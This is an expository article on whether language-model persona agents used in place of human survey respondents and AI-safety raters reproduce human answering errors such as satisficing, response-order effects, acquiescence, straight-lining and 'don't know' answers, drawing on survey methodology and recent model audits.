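# Do Language-Model Stand-Ins for Human Raters Make Human Errors? Satisficing and Item Nonresponse as a Test

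## Survey answers, human raters and their language-model stand-ins

A language-model stand-in is a large language model that takes the place of a person who would otherwise answer a survey, rate the output of an AI system or try the system out as a user. Researchers use stand-ins because people are slow and expensive. Researchers in survey methodology, the branch of social science that studies how to collect answers, have spent decades working out which mistakes people make when they answer and when they make them. Whether stand-ins make the same mistakes is an empirical question, and whether it is desirable that they do depends on what the answers are for.

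For the DICES collection of safety ratings, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. The people in those conversations had been trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater (a person who judges AI outputs; many papers say "annotator") answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to each item on a list of possible harms, biases and falsehoods. A trust-and-safety expert separately gave every conversation a reference, or "gold", label. Aroyo and colleagues later removed 19 raters for poor work, some because they had finished suspiciously fast and others because they had given every conversation the same label. Agreement on the panel was low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24,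 where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

A team with a new chatbot might want such a panel every week. It could prompt a language model 123 times, each time describing a different person (e.g. a 24-year-old Black woman or a 58-year-old white man) and asking for that person's ratings. A stand-in that answers from such a description is called a persona agent. Using persona agents would save the team a good deal of money, but the team would have to decide whether its panel should include counterparts of the 19 people who did the job badly.

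### How people arrive at an answer, and where they go wrong

The standard account of how people answer survey questions, by the psychologists Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), has four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgement and choosing an option. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, apply these steps to people who label data for AI systems, and they fit the safety panel well. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, gives a wording of the question for a sister collection of DICES. This wording directs the rater to the last chatbot response and asks, "do you perceive it to be unsafe overall for any reason".

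The first step is comprehension, which Effortmark's *Book review* of the psychologists' work says involves attending to the instructions, identifying the information requested, and linking the question's key terms to concepts. A rater can skip the word "last", or take "unsafe" to mean "rude". The next step is retrieval, in which the rater searches memory for whatever bears on the case, such as whether a medical claim in the reply is true. The rater may have forgotten this or never known it. The rater then has to combine this information into a judgement, and may not bother. Finally, the rater has to fit the judgement to one of the three options, none of which describes faint unease about a reply. People also go back and forth between steps; seeing "Unsure" on the screen may change how a rater understands the question. All of this takes effort, and many people save some of it by satisficing,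 which means settling for an answer that is good enough.

The scheme is a theory about people, and a language model need not go through the same steps. For stand-ins, it is mainly useful as a list of points where their answers may differ from human ones.

Classical test theory, as Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, recall, writes the outcome of the process as X = T + E. X is the answer on record, T is the true score and E is error. In its simplest form the theory treats E as random. Trochim, in *Measurement Error*, divides it into a random and a systematic part, which gives

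X = T + S + R.

The random part, R, shifts answers in no consistent direction, as when the same rater gives a slightly different answer on another afternoon. The systematic part, S, shifts them in one direction. The UN Statistics Division gives the example of respondents who forget to report income from a second or third job, which makes their reported incomes too low. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* illustrates the difference with a hypothetical survey run 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 estimates is their variance, and the gap between their mean and the truth is their bias.

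Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. If n raters make independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the random error in their mean has standard deviation σ/√n. For example, a reply might deserve a harm score of 60 out of 100, while raters' scores have a standard deviation of 20 and are all 10 points too low because of how the raters read the scale. Averaging a hundred raters reduces the standard deviation of the mean to 2, and averaging ten thousand reduces it to 0.2, but in both cases the mean stays near 50.

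For income, T is a fact that somebody could look up. For "is this reply unsafe?", T is less obvious, and is usually defined as the answer this rater would give if nothing had gone wrong in the asking or the answering. T then depends on the rater as well as the reply, so two raters can disagree without either being in error. Expertise does not always remove the disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate, because they brought different clinical frameworks to the task.

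Sometimes there may be no T. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to identical content, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, answers from people who had no opinion to report. The sample is small and the classification rests on judgement, but scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same exchange are hard to reconcile with a stable preference.

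### A safety rating is a survey answer

On a screen, a rating task looks like a web survey, with a prompt and some options, but Eckman and colleagues point out several differences. A survey asks many different questions, mostly about the respondent, and then ends, whereas a rating task repeats nearly the same question about things outside the rater, often until the rater chooses to stop. Surveys are also meant to estimate something about a population, while labels are usually used to train a model. Survey findings therefore might not have carried over to rating tasks.

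Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a labeling task changes the labels people give. In a split-ballot experiment, they randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of one task, marking tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. The 3,000 tweets and the definitions were the same in every layout. With both labels on one screen, people marked 51.6% of tweets offensive and 26.8% hateful. People who went through their whole batch for offensiveness, and then again for hate, marked 59.0% offensive and 31.8% hateful. In the opposite order, the figures were 54.4% and 33.5%. Splitting the task into two passes therefore raised both percentages, whichever label came first. Random assignment rules out the explanation that one group had more easily offended people in it. Nobody knows which layout comes closest to the truth, and Kern and colleagues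 do not claim to.

Inconsistent raters can also score systematically higher or lower than consistent ones. In a set of harm ratings called PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, a team that kept every rater, assuming their noise would cancel out, would have reached the opposite verdict on those prompts from a team that filtered.

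A clearer example of systematic error comes from DICES itself. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a short set of readable rules, such as "unsafe if the conversation contains X and Y", to each rater's labels and to the expert's. They then looked for rules that a rater followed and the expert did not. Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved harmfully, even if the chatbot's reply was fine, although the task was to judge the reply. Oesterling and colleagues class this as a misunderstanding, and distinguish it from cases where the instructions were vague (is changing the subject a good enough response to a hateful remark?) or where groups of raters held different values. They inferred it from labels alone, so a few of these raters may have understood the task and found any polite reply to such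 a user unacceptable, though a misreading is the more likely explanation for most.

The size of such an error varies from item to item. Let q be the share of the panel that misreads the task, a the share of raters who would call the reply unsafe, and b the share who would call the whole conversation unsafe. The recorded "unsafe" share is then (1 − q)a + qb instead of a, so the error is q(b − a). When the user and chatbot are both polite, a and b are about equal and the error is close to zero. When an abusive user gets a mild answer, a might be 0.1 and b 0.9. If a fifth of the panel misreads the task in that case, the recorded share rises from 10% to 26%.

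High agreement would not protect against shared errors. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. They point out that raters can agree with one another while all of them misinterpret the concept. In the notation above, S is then large and R is small, and anyone who measures quality by agreement will mistake the panel for an excellent one.

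### How researchers build stand-ins

The prompt for a persona agent consists of a description of a person, a question and the answer options. The researcher either lets the model write an answer or records the probability it assigns to each option.

Doing this in bulk goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They worked with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and wrote a first-person backstory for each of thousands of real survey participants: "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." To simulate a vote they let the model complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probabilities of the two candidates. A set of persona agents that is meant to represent a population is a silicon sample, a term that Argyle and colleagues coined. The statistical idea is simple. A model's overall picture of how people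 vote is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

with V for the vote, B for the backstory and the sum running over all backstories. The writers of internet text are not a cross-section of any electorate, so the model's own P(B) is wrong. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the backgrounds of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large representative survey. What remains is the assumption that the model has P(V | B) right, meaning that it knows how people of a given background vote.

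GPT-3's aggregate vote shares were close to those of the human respondents. The simulated Republican share was 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the respondents, 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020, an election held after the model's training text ended. Person by person, simulated and reported votes agreed in 85% to 89% of cases. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the backstories included party identification. For strong partisans, whose party nearly determines their vote, agreement was 97% each year. For independents it was 59%, 62% and 53%, not far from chance. The person-by-person comparison also rounded each probability to a definite vote, so a backstory with a 55% chance of voting Republican counted as a certain Republican vote, which removed the randomness from the answers. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that the model could simulate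 a particular individual.

Later studies mostly sample one answer per call to the model and treat it as a draw from the people who fit the description. This assumption is doubtful for chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model correctly described a 70/30 split when asked for the distribution, but gave the same answer in all 200 calls when asked to sample from it. Suchecki and Florès, who built 14,000 persona agents one-to-one from respondents to the European Social Survey, report over-determination, meaning that the description fixes an agent's answers far more strongly than it fixes real people's. Whoever builds the stand-ins also has many choices to make. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025)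 examines four: the model, its temperature (a setting for randomness) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of collecting answers on a scale. Using a newer model does not guarantee human-like samples. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a fast and a slow way of drawing samples from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and finds that both diverge meaningfully from the human samples.

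A digital twin is a persona agent for one real person. Its prompt contains that person's earlier answers or an interview transcript, and the natural test is to ask the person and the twin the same new questions and compare their answers. Twins and silicon samples are less distinct than their names suggest. In their third study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth, which is roughly how one makes a twin, though they judged the results only in aggregate.

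A simulated user is a model that holds a conversation with the AI system under test. The builder gives it a description of a user, a goal (change a flight, get advice on a rash) and perhaps some facts to reveal only on request. It then exchanges messages with the system until it reaches the goal or runs out of turns. Because each message depends on the system's last reply, an early misunderstanding can change the rest of the conversation, which cannot happen when a persona agent selects a survey answer.

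### Which errors a stand-in should make

Matching the human error rate is not enough to make a stand-in realistic. Suppose 100 raters label the replies in 100 conversations, 20 of which pair an abusive user with a harmless reply. Sixty of the raters judge the whole conversation instead of just the reply, so they get those 20 items wrong, and all other labels are correct. The error rate is 12%, and the majority verdict is wrong on all 20 items. Now suppose 100 persona agents label the same conversations, and 12% of their otherwise correct labels are flipped at random. The error rate is the same, but the majority verdict is almost certain to be right on every item. Some of the flipped labels also mark unsafe replies as safe, a mistake that none of the human raters made.

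A stand-in's errors are realistic, then, if they occur for the same kinds of people, on the same items and in the same direction as human errors. To check this, a researcher needs human answers to each item and a way to tell mistakes from differences of opinion, which is seldom easy for safety ratings. The standard is demanding, and how much of it a stand-in has to meet depends on what it is used for.

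When the task is to find the correct answer, human error is unwanted. A team checking whether a reply breaks a written rule has no use for raters who misread the rule, so hyper-accuracy, a stand-in's tendency to be right more often than the people it represents, is an advantage. The right standard is the expert label. Agreement among models is a poor substitute, for the reason Harvey and colleagues give for people. Models also do not agree very well. On a set of replies about drugs and weapons, Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of five models gave conflicting safety labels for 10% to 20% of the samples.

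A forecast of what people will say or do, however, has to include their mistakes. A poll respondent who misreads the question is still counted in the published result. Forecasting the average answer requires reproducing only the systematic part of the error, but forecasting anything that depends on the spread of answers requires the random part too. Spread matters a great deal in small panels, and most rating tasks, according to Aroyo and colleagues, use only three to five raters per conversation. If 30% of people would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe with probability 3(0.3)² − 2(0.3)³, or about 22%, while three persona agents that all give the most common answer will never call it unsafe.

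The remaining job is to test a procedure that relies on human judgement, such as a new wording of the instructions, a rule for combining votes or a filter for bad raters. For this job, stand-ins must reproduce the systematic part of human error. The random part is easy to add with a random-number generator once somebody has measured its size. If the team with the weekly panel rewrites its instructions so that nobody overlooks the word "last", persona agents that never overlook it will do equally well with the old and new wordings, and the team won't learn whether the change helps. Filters present the same problem. A check for speed and uniform labels catches the rater who marks everything "No" but misses a careful rater who takes a normal amount of time, varies the answers and judges the wrong thing. To find out whether another filter would catch that rater, the team needs stand-ins that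 judge the wrong thing in the same way.

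## Satisficing: how people save effort, and whether models do the same

Survey methodology has a theory that makes fairly definite predictions about the mistakes people make when they save effort, so researchers can check whether stand-ins make the same ones. The theory builds on the work of the social scientist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s described satisficing as something people do with many kinds of problems. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied this idea to surveys in *Satisficing*. An interviewer asks for a lot of mental work, such as counting the past year's visits to the doctor or forming a view on one political controversy after another, and offers little in return. Some people do the work anyway because they want to help or enjoy giving their opinion, but Krosnick and Alwin suspected that for many of them this motivation fades early in the interview.

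### Weak and strong satisficing

Krosnick developed the idea in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), which distinguishes weak from strong satisficing. A respondent who satisfices weakly goes through all four steps of answering, but less thoroughly. One who satisfices strongly skips the middle two, retrieval and judgement, and gives an answer that looks reasonable. For example, a rater on the chatbot safety panel satisfices weakly by skimming a reply, noticing one doubtful phrase and marking "Yes", and strongly by marking "No" without considering the reply at all.

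Both forms of satisficing leave signs in the data. A respondent who satisfices weakly may take the first acceptable option instead of comparing them all. This produces a response-order effect, a change in answers caused only by the order of the options. On paper or on a screen, it mostly favours options near the top (a primacy effect). When an interviewer reads the options aloud, it tends to favour the last ones, which are freshest in memory (a recency effect). The other sign of weak satisficing is acquiescence, agreeing with statements whatever they say. It takes less work to think of one reason a statement might be true than to also look for reasons it might be false.

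Signs of strong satisficing include giving every item in a block the same rating (straight-lining) and saying "don't know" to avoid forming an opinion. Respondents may also endorse the status quo when a question proposes a policy change, or pick an answer at random (mental coin-flipping).

According to the theory, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a review of the research, write this as

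p(satisficing) = a₁ · difficulty / (a₂ · ability × a₃ · motivation),

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. It would be a mistake to take the formula too literally, since motivation has no natural unit and nothing keeps the right-hand side below 1. What matters is that the factors multiply. Suppose an able and willing respondent satisfices on 5% of easy questions. Someone with half the ability and half the motivation then does so on 20% of them. If the questions become twice as difficult, the figures rise to 10% and 40%, so the same change adds 5 points for one person and 20 for the other. Hard questions should therefore do most of their damage among the people who are least able or least willing to answer them.

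### An eight-point order effect

Consider a split-ballot experiment in which half the respondents see a certain option at the top of the list and the other half see it at the bottom. Suppose that 20% of respondents satisfice, and that they pick the option 60% of the time when it comes first and 20% of the time when it comes last. The other 80% think about the question and pick the option 30% of the time, wherever it stands. Its total share is then

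- 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 36% when it comes first, and
- 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 28% when it comes last.

The order effect is 8 points, and a fifth of the respondents produce all of it. In general, an order effect equals s(f − l), where s is the share of respondents who satisfice and f and l are the rates at which they pick the option in first and last place. We therefore can't tell from an order effect alone how many people satisfice. If 40% of respondents satisficed and the gap between f and l were 20 points, the effect would also be 8 points.

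Survey designers usually deal with order effects by shuffling the options for each respondent, which removes the advantage of being listed first. In this example, giving half the respondents each order brings the option's share to 32%. This is still 2 points above the share among careful respondents, because the satisficers' answers are still in the data and they pick the option 40% of the time on average.

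Now suppose that half the respondents have little education and half have a lot, and that 30% of the first group satisfice but only 10% of the second. The order effect is then 12 points in the first group and 4 in the second, but still 8 points overall. A silicon sample in which every persona agent had an 8-point order effect would match the human total but understate the effect in the first group and overstate it in the second.

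Finding out which groups satisfice takes more data than detecting the order effect itself. With 1,000 respondents, 500 for each order, the standard error of the overall effect is about 2.9 points, so an effect of 8 points is easy to detect. The difference in effect between the two education groups is also 8 points (12 minus 4), but its standard error is about 5.9 points because it compares four cells of 250 people each, so the same survey is too small to detect it reliably.

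### The evidence from people

Krosnick and Alwin tested their idea on data from the 1980 General Social Survey, which interviewed 1,468 American adults face to face. Interviewers asked a randomly chosen third of them to rate the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, good manners and being neat and clean, on a five-point scale from "extremely important" to "not important at all". Since all 13 qualities are desirable, a respondent could save effort by calling them all extremely important.

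Of the 468 people who rated the qualities, 9.8% gave all 13 the same rating, and about 42% gave the same rating to at least nine. Less educated respondents varied their ratings less. The variance of a person's ratings averaged 0.32 among people who had not finished high school, 0.39 among high-school graduates, 0.50 among people with some college and 0.63 among college graduates. The correlation between education and variance was 0.25, which is modest but in the direction the theory predicts, if schooling is a fair measure of ability.

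Krosnick and Alwin's results did not support the prediction about motivation. Parents have more reason than other people to care about the qualities of children, so they should have put more thought into the ratings, but they did not vary their ratings more than non-parents did. Krosnick and Alwin offered several explanations, including that parenthood is a crude measure of how much the topic matters to someone. It's also possible that interest in a topic does little to prevent satisficing.

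Someone who rates all 13 qualities as extremely important may mean it. Krosnick and Alwin could not rule this out for any one person, but they had indirect evidence that many uniform ratings hid real preferences. In earlier studies that required people to rank such qualities, those who valued self-direction in children tended to care less about conformity. In the rating data, the correlation between the two values was only −0.12. As Krosnick and Alwin removed the people with the most uniform ratings, step by step, the correlation strengthened to −0.47, much closer to the pattern in the rankings. By the last step they had removed well over 40% of the sample, some of whom may have been sincere, so the final figure describes a select group.

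Satisficing does not always distort results this much. In *Assessing survey satisficing*, Vriesema and Gehlbach (2019) examined 409,721 school students' answers to a survey of social and emotional learning. Satisficing was common but affected data quality less than they had expected. The difference may be partly because Krosnick and Alwin studied correlations between ratings on the same scale, which straight-lining pushes upwards.

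Roberts and colleagues looked at the research as a whole. They collected 141 journal articles, published between 1987 and 2015, that compared answer quality between groups or conditions. Of the 78 articles that examined task difficulty, 58 reported a statistically significant effect. The figures were 39 of 57 for motivation and 39 of 64 for ability. These totals include effects in the wrong direction, so a count by sign is more informative:

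| Sign of satisficing | Articles that examined it | Effect as predicted | Effect in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Straight-lining and similar patterns | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |

If low effort were unrelated to a supposed sign of satisficing, significant effects should contradict the prediction about as often as they agree with it. This is nearly true for acquiescence and straight-lining. The evidence supports the theory much better for response-order effects and "don't know" answers, although Roberts and colleagues warn that journals may not have published studies that found no effect.

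The review also offers evidence on whether the three factors multiply. Sixty-four articles examined more than one factor and so could have tested for this, but only half reported a significant interaction. Small samples could explain why some of the others did not, for the reason given in the education example. Still, the evidence is thin for multiplication, which is the most distinctive part of the theory.

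Education also predicts poor answering less reliably than the 1980 data suggest. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?*, published by Statistics Canada, finds that the associations of age and education with poor answering differ by survey and by type of behaviour. It concludes that such answering cannot be clearly attributed to the respondent's cognitive ability and may depend largely on the survey and its questions. So a persona agent that became more careless whenever its description mentioned less schooling would fit the child-qualities data but be wrong about other surveys.

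### Low effort or a habit of answering

The results for acquiescence and straight-lining may be weak because these behaviors often have little to do with effort. Some people may tend to agree, or to prefer the ends of a scale, on any questionnaire. Survey researchers call these tendencies response styles. Roberts and colleagues think individuals and cultures probably differ in how readily they agree, for reasons other than ability or motivation.

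Conversational norms are another possible explanation. Krosnick and Alwin themselves acknowledged that respondents may be trying to meet the expectations a question conveys, or to make a good impression on the interviewer. A person who hears "Wouldn't you agree that the country is more united now?" may take it as an invitation to agree, as they might in ordinary conversation. Such a respondent has made the effort needed to understand the question, and perhaps slightly more.

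The explanations make different predictions when a researcher changes how much effort a question takes. A stable response style should show up on easy and hard questions alike. An answer that follows conversational norms should change with the phrasing, even when the question stays equally hard. Satisficing should increase with difficulty and decrease when respondents have a reason to take care. Most research does not try to separate these explanations. Roberts and colleagues note that few studies measure satisficing directly. The theory is also hard to refute because, as they note, researchers who find no sign of satisficing usually conclude that it was absent from their survey, not that the theory is wrong.

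Response-order effects are therefore the best place to start when judging stand-ins. They are better supported as a sign of low effort than acquiescence or straight-lining, and researchers can measure them with a split-ballot experiment even without knowing the correct answer.

### Order and wording effects in models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, ran such experiments on nine models, mainly versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took questions from the US Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and wrote a second version of each to trigger one of five biases known from surveys of people. To test for response-order bias, they reversed the options. To test for acquiescence, they turned a choice between two statements into a question that invited agreement. They collected 50 answers to each version from each model.

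As a control, Tjuatja and colleagues also made versions of the questions with typos or scrambled letters, which do not normally change people's answers. If a model's answers shift when "years" becomes "yeans", then a shift after the answer options are reordered may only reflect general instability. Including the controls, the set had 2,578 pairs of questions.

No model behaved like people on all five biases, and every model reacted to some of the harmless changes. The largest Llama 2 model without chat training was the most human-like, but it still reacted to typos or scrambled letters in the questions for three of the five biases. Chat models trained with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers) reacted less to the wordings that sway people and more to the typos.

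Two other results matter more for today's stand-ins than these old models' scores. People are easier to sway when they are unsure of their opinion, but Tjuatja and colleagues found that uncertainty about the original question did not make a model more susceptible to the biased version. They also found that how well a model reproduced the distribution of human opinions did not predict whether it reacted to wording as people do. A team that checks its silicon sample against published poll results has therefore learned little about the sample's response errors. The comparison is weakened, however, because the human side consisted of the directions of effects in earlier research, and nobody put the same pairs of questions to people.

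*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) tested later models, three sizes of Llama 3.1, on a labelling task. The models read 816 abstracts of biomedical papers and labelled each paper's main contribution as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then changed the question in three separate ways, by reordering the options and giving each a new letter, by reordering them but letting each keep its letter, and by asking what was *not* the main contribution. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, depending on the model and the change to the question. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, was the most consistent, but reordering the options still changed some of its labels.

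It is useful to vary an option's letter separately from its place in the list, because the first option is normally labeled A. A person who takes the first acceptable option is responding to its place. A model that often picks the first option may instead prefer the letter A, and would keep choosing A if that letter moved down the list. Reversing the options but still lettering them A to D does not distinguish these two explanations.

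Models from 2026 still answer differently depending on how a questionnaire is presented. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer 68 statements about work on behalf of real Lithuanian employees. Keeping the same profiles but giving the questionnaire in English instead of Lithuanian moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 scale points, compared with 0.05 points between two runs of the same questionnaire. Splitting the questionnaire into separate calls also changed the scores, in one model drastically. Bilingual people might also answer differently in their two languages, and the study had no human data on this, so the result shows that models are sensitive to presentation but not whether people are sensitive in the same way.

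It can be hard to tell how much of a model's apparent opinion remains after correcting for the order and labels of the answer options. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up on newer models, cites research in which this correction moved models' survey answers towards a uniform distribution, where every option is equally likely. To the extent that this holds for a given stand-in, its answers came from the layout of the question and were weak evidence of the views of the people it was meant to represent.

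### Agreement and use of the scale

The 2026 audits also measured response styles. The human data came from 263 employees who answered a questionnaire about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each model received profiles of 100 of these employees, with 11 fields including gender, age, education and position, and filled in the questionnaire as each person.

A person who agrees with many statements may really hold those views, so agreement alone doesn't establish acquiescence. To separate the two, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the two scales on which some statements are worded in the opposite direction to the rest. Somebody who likes change might give 4 out of 5 to "I enjoy change at work" and 2 to "Changes annoy me". These average to 3, the midpoint, so the attitude cancels out. A respondent who gives 4 to both averages 4, and the extra point measures agreement regardless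 of content.

On this index, the 37 models agreed slightly more than the employees did, by an average of 0.24 standard deviations of the human index. The difference was positive for 29 models. Across all 37, it ranged widely, from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

The models differed more from people in how they used the scale. They chose the endpoints 22 percentage points less often on average, and the midpoint 17 points more often. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across the items was 0.79 scale points for the models and 1.19 for the employees. The models answered this way even though the prompt had told them to use the full scale.

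The last of these measures is close to the one that Krosnick and Alwin used, and in their data low variation within a person counted as a sign of satisficing. By the same rule, the models would look like respondents who are not trying very hard. But the oppositely worded statements show otherwise. A straight-liner who gives 4 to everything gives 4 to "I enjoy change at work" and to "Changes annoy me". In a sample with many straight-liners, each with a favourite number, the answers to the two kinds of statement would tend to rise and fall together. In all 31 models for which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked this, the correlation was negative. The models were responding to what the statements said, and merely kept their answers within a narrow band. (A later section deals with what this narrowness does to results.)

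Models may also show a milder form of straight-lining. From reading the answers, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model sometimes gives one number early in the questionnaire, such as 4 for positive statements, and repeats it for other statements with similar wording. This would resemble the behavior Krosnick and Alwin described in people who pick an anchoring point on the scale and rate everything there.

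The follow-up audit gives a reason to doubt that acquiescence is a fixed property of a model. It compared 47 ordinary generative models with 14 decision models, language models that return a probability for each point of the scale instead of writing an answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna comes in both forms. Its acquiescence was 0.53 human standard deviations above the employees' level when it wrote its answers, and 1.48 above when it served as a decision model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not confirm that the two services run the same underlying model, and the prompts also differed. Whatever caused the gap, a user who chose GPT-6 Luna by name could have got either level of agreement.

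### Whether a model can satisfice

The term satisficing covers both a pattern of answers and its explanation, which is that people take shortcuts because thinking takes effort. An ordinary language model answering directly performs about the same amount of computation for each piece of text it reads or writes, whether the question is easy or hard, and stopping early brings no benefit. Its answers can also depend on the order of the options for other reasons. As Li explains, this type of model processes text from left to right, and each part can draw only on what came before it. The model processes the third option with information about the first two, but it processes the first without information about the third. It therefore treats the options differently without saving any effort.

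Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, come closer to having effort to save, because users can often set how much reasoning they do. If their biases came from thinking too little, more reasoning should reduce them. Tjuatja and colleagues let their models explain their reasoning before answering, and it made little difference to the biases. In the audit of 37 models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared minimal with high reasoning effort in six. High effort made the answers of three models more like the human data and those of the other three less like it. Neither test settles whether more reasoning reduces the biases, because the first used models that are now several generations old and the second measured overall similarity to people instead of particular biases.

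Li argues the opposite, that satisficing describes well what models do when they label texts. This is a claim about behaviour, so it doesn't depend on whether models get bored. A satisficing respondent gives an acceptable answer without engaging with the content, and a model can do the same by relying on superficial cues or choosing the most common label. In Li's data, 79% of the papers had the label "new finding", so a model could give every paper that label without processing the abstracts and still agree with the experts about four times out of five. Accuracy would not reveal this shortcut, but changing the order of the options or reversing the question might. Li found that about half of the "correct" labels in the rare categories were unreliable by this kind of test.

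Parts of the theory also seem to carry over. Larger models were more consistent, which looks like an effect of ability, and the rare categories were the least reliable, which looks like an effect of difficulty. The comparison is useful for deciding which labels to trust, and Li's checks work whether or not "satisficing" is the right word.

The link with difficulty is weaker evidence than it appears, however. Li set the temperature to zero, so the model always gave its most probable label. If reordering the options shifts five percentage points of probability from one label to another, a label that leads by 90% to 10% stays the most probable, but one that leads by 52% to 48% does not. Uncertain cases will therefore change more often even if the order has the same effect on the probabilities in every case. Tjuatja and colleagues looked at whole distributions of answers, which avoids this threshold,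 and found no greater susceptibility under uncertainty. The two studies used different models and kinds of question, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the second is the more direct test of whether difficulty makes a model easier to sway.

The parallel with ability has a different problem when the model is a stand-in, because the ability that should matter is that of the person described, not the model's. A very large model answering as someone who left school at 15 may be steadier than that person would be, and a small model answering as a professor may be less steady. Persona agents do respond to education in other ways. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the education in a profile, the answers moved by 0.33 human standard deviations on average, nearly always in the direction of the difference between the human groups. But those answers were about attitudes and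 behaviour, and the shift doesn't show whether the agents also became more prone to agree or to pick the first option.

A direct test would put the same questions to people and to persona agents, with the options in both orders. The questions would range from easy to hard, and the personas would vary in education. Some versions would contain typos, to detect general instability. If order effects were larger for the same kinds of people and on the same questions in both groups, the agents would have reproduced the pattern of satisficing. For many purposes, it would then not matter that no effort was involved.

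The cause of the order effect would matter if a team used the stand-ins to improve a questionnaire. Suppose the team simplifies a hard question, and the share of people who satisfice falls from 20% to 10%. With the figures from the earlier example, the human order effect falls from 8 points to 4. If the team had instead tested the new wording on persona agents whose 8-point effect came from a preference for the letter A, the effect would have stayed at 8 points, because the simpler question still uses that letter. The team would then have dropped a change that works.

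## "Don't know", skipped questions and the middle option

In the review by Roberts and colleagues, "don't know" answers were the best-supported sign of satisficing apart from response-order effects. They are hard to interpret because many people who say "don't know" really don't know. Suppose a chatbot tells a user how much of a painkiller is safe to take, and a rater on the safety panel marks the reply "Unsure". The rater may have barely read the reply, or may have thought hard about it and still not know whether the dose is right.

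Item nonresponse occurs when someone answers some survey questions but not others. The reasons for it matter as much as the amount, because they determine who leaves questions unanswered and which ones.

### Why people leave questions unanswered

Beatty and Herrmann (2002), in *To Answer or Not to Answer*, describe nonresponse as the outcome of a decision. The decision depends first on how much of the requested information the respondent has. People know their age immediately, but recalling last year's visits to the doctor takes some effort. Most people can't recall what they spent on food last March but could estimate it, and they have no basis for estimating a stranger's salary. The respondent then judges whether what they know is good enough for the question. Someone who would answer "roughly how much did you spend?" may say "don't know" if asked for an exact amount. The decision also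 depends on what the respondent wants to reveal, since people who know their exact income may prefer to keep it to themselves.

Respondents can get this decision wrong by withholding an answer that would have been good enough (an error of omission) or by giving one that has no basis (an error of commission). An interviewer who presses for answers will probably get fewer errors of omission and more of commission, so a low rate of missing answers doesn't show that the data are good.

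The model fits questions of fact best. With opinions, a respondent may also have no view, or may have thought about the matter at length and be torn. Together with satisficing, this gives at least five reasons why a safety rater might mark "Unsure", and a team that wanted fewer such answers would need a different remedy for each:

| Reason | What the rater might be thinking | What might help |
|---|---|---|
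| No information | "I can't tell whether this dose is right." | A reference text to check against |
| No opinion | "I've never thought about whether jokes like this do harm." | Probably nothing, since pressure only produces guesses |
| Ambivalence | "This is useful advice, but some people would misuse it." | Separate questions about usefulness and risk |
| Unwillingness to tell | "I don't want my employer to see my view on abortion." | A credible promise of anonymity |
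| Saving effort | "This reply is very long." | Shorter tasks or better pay |

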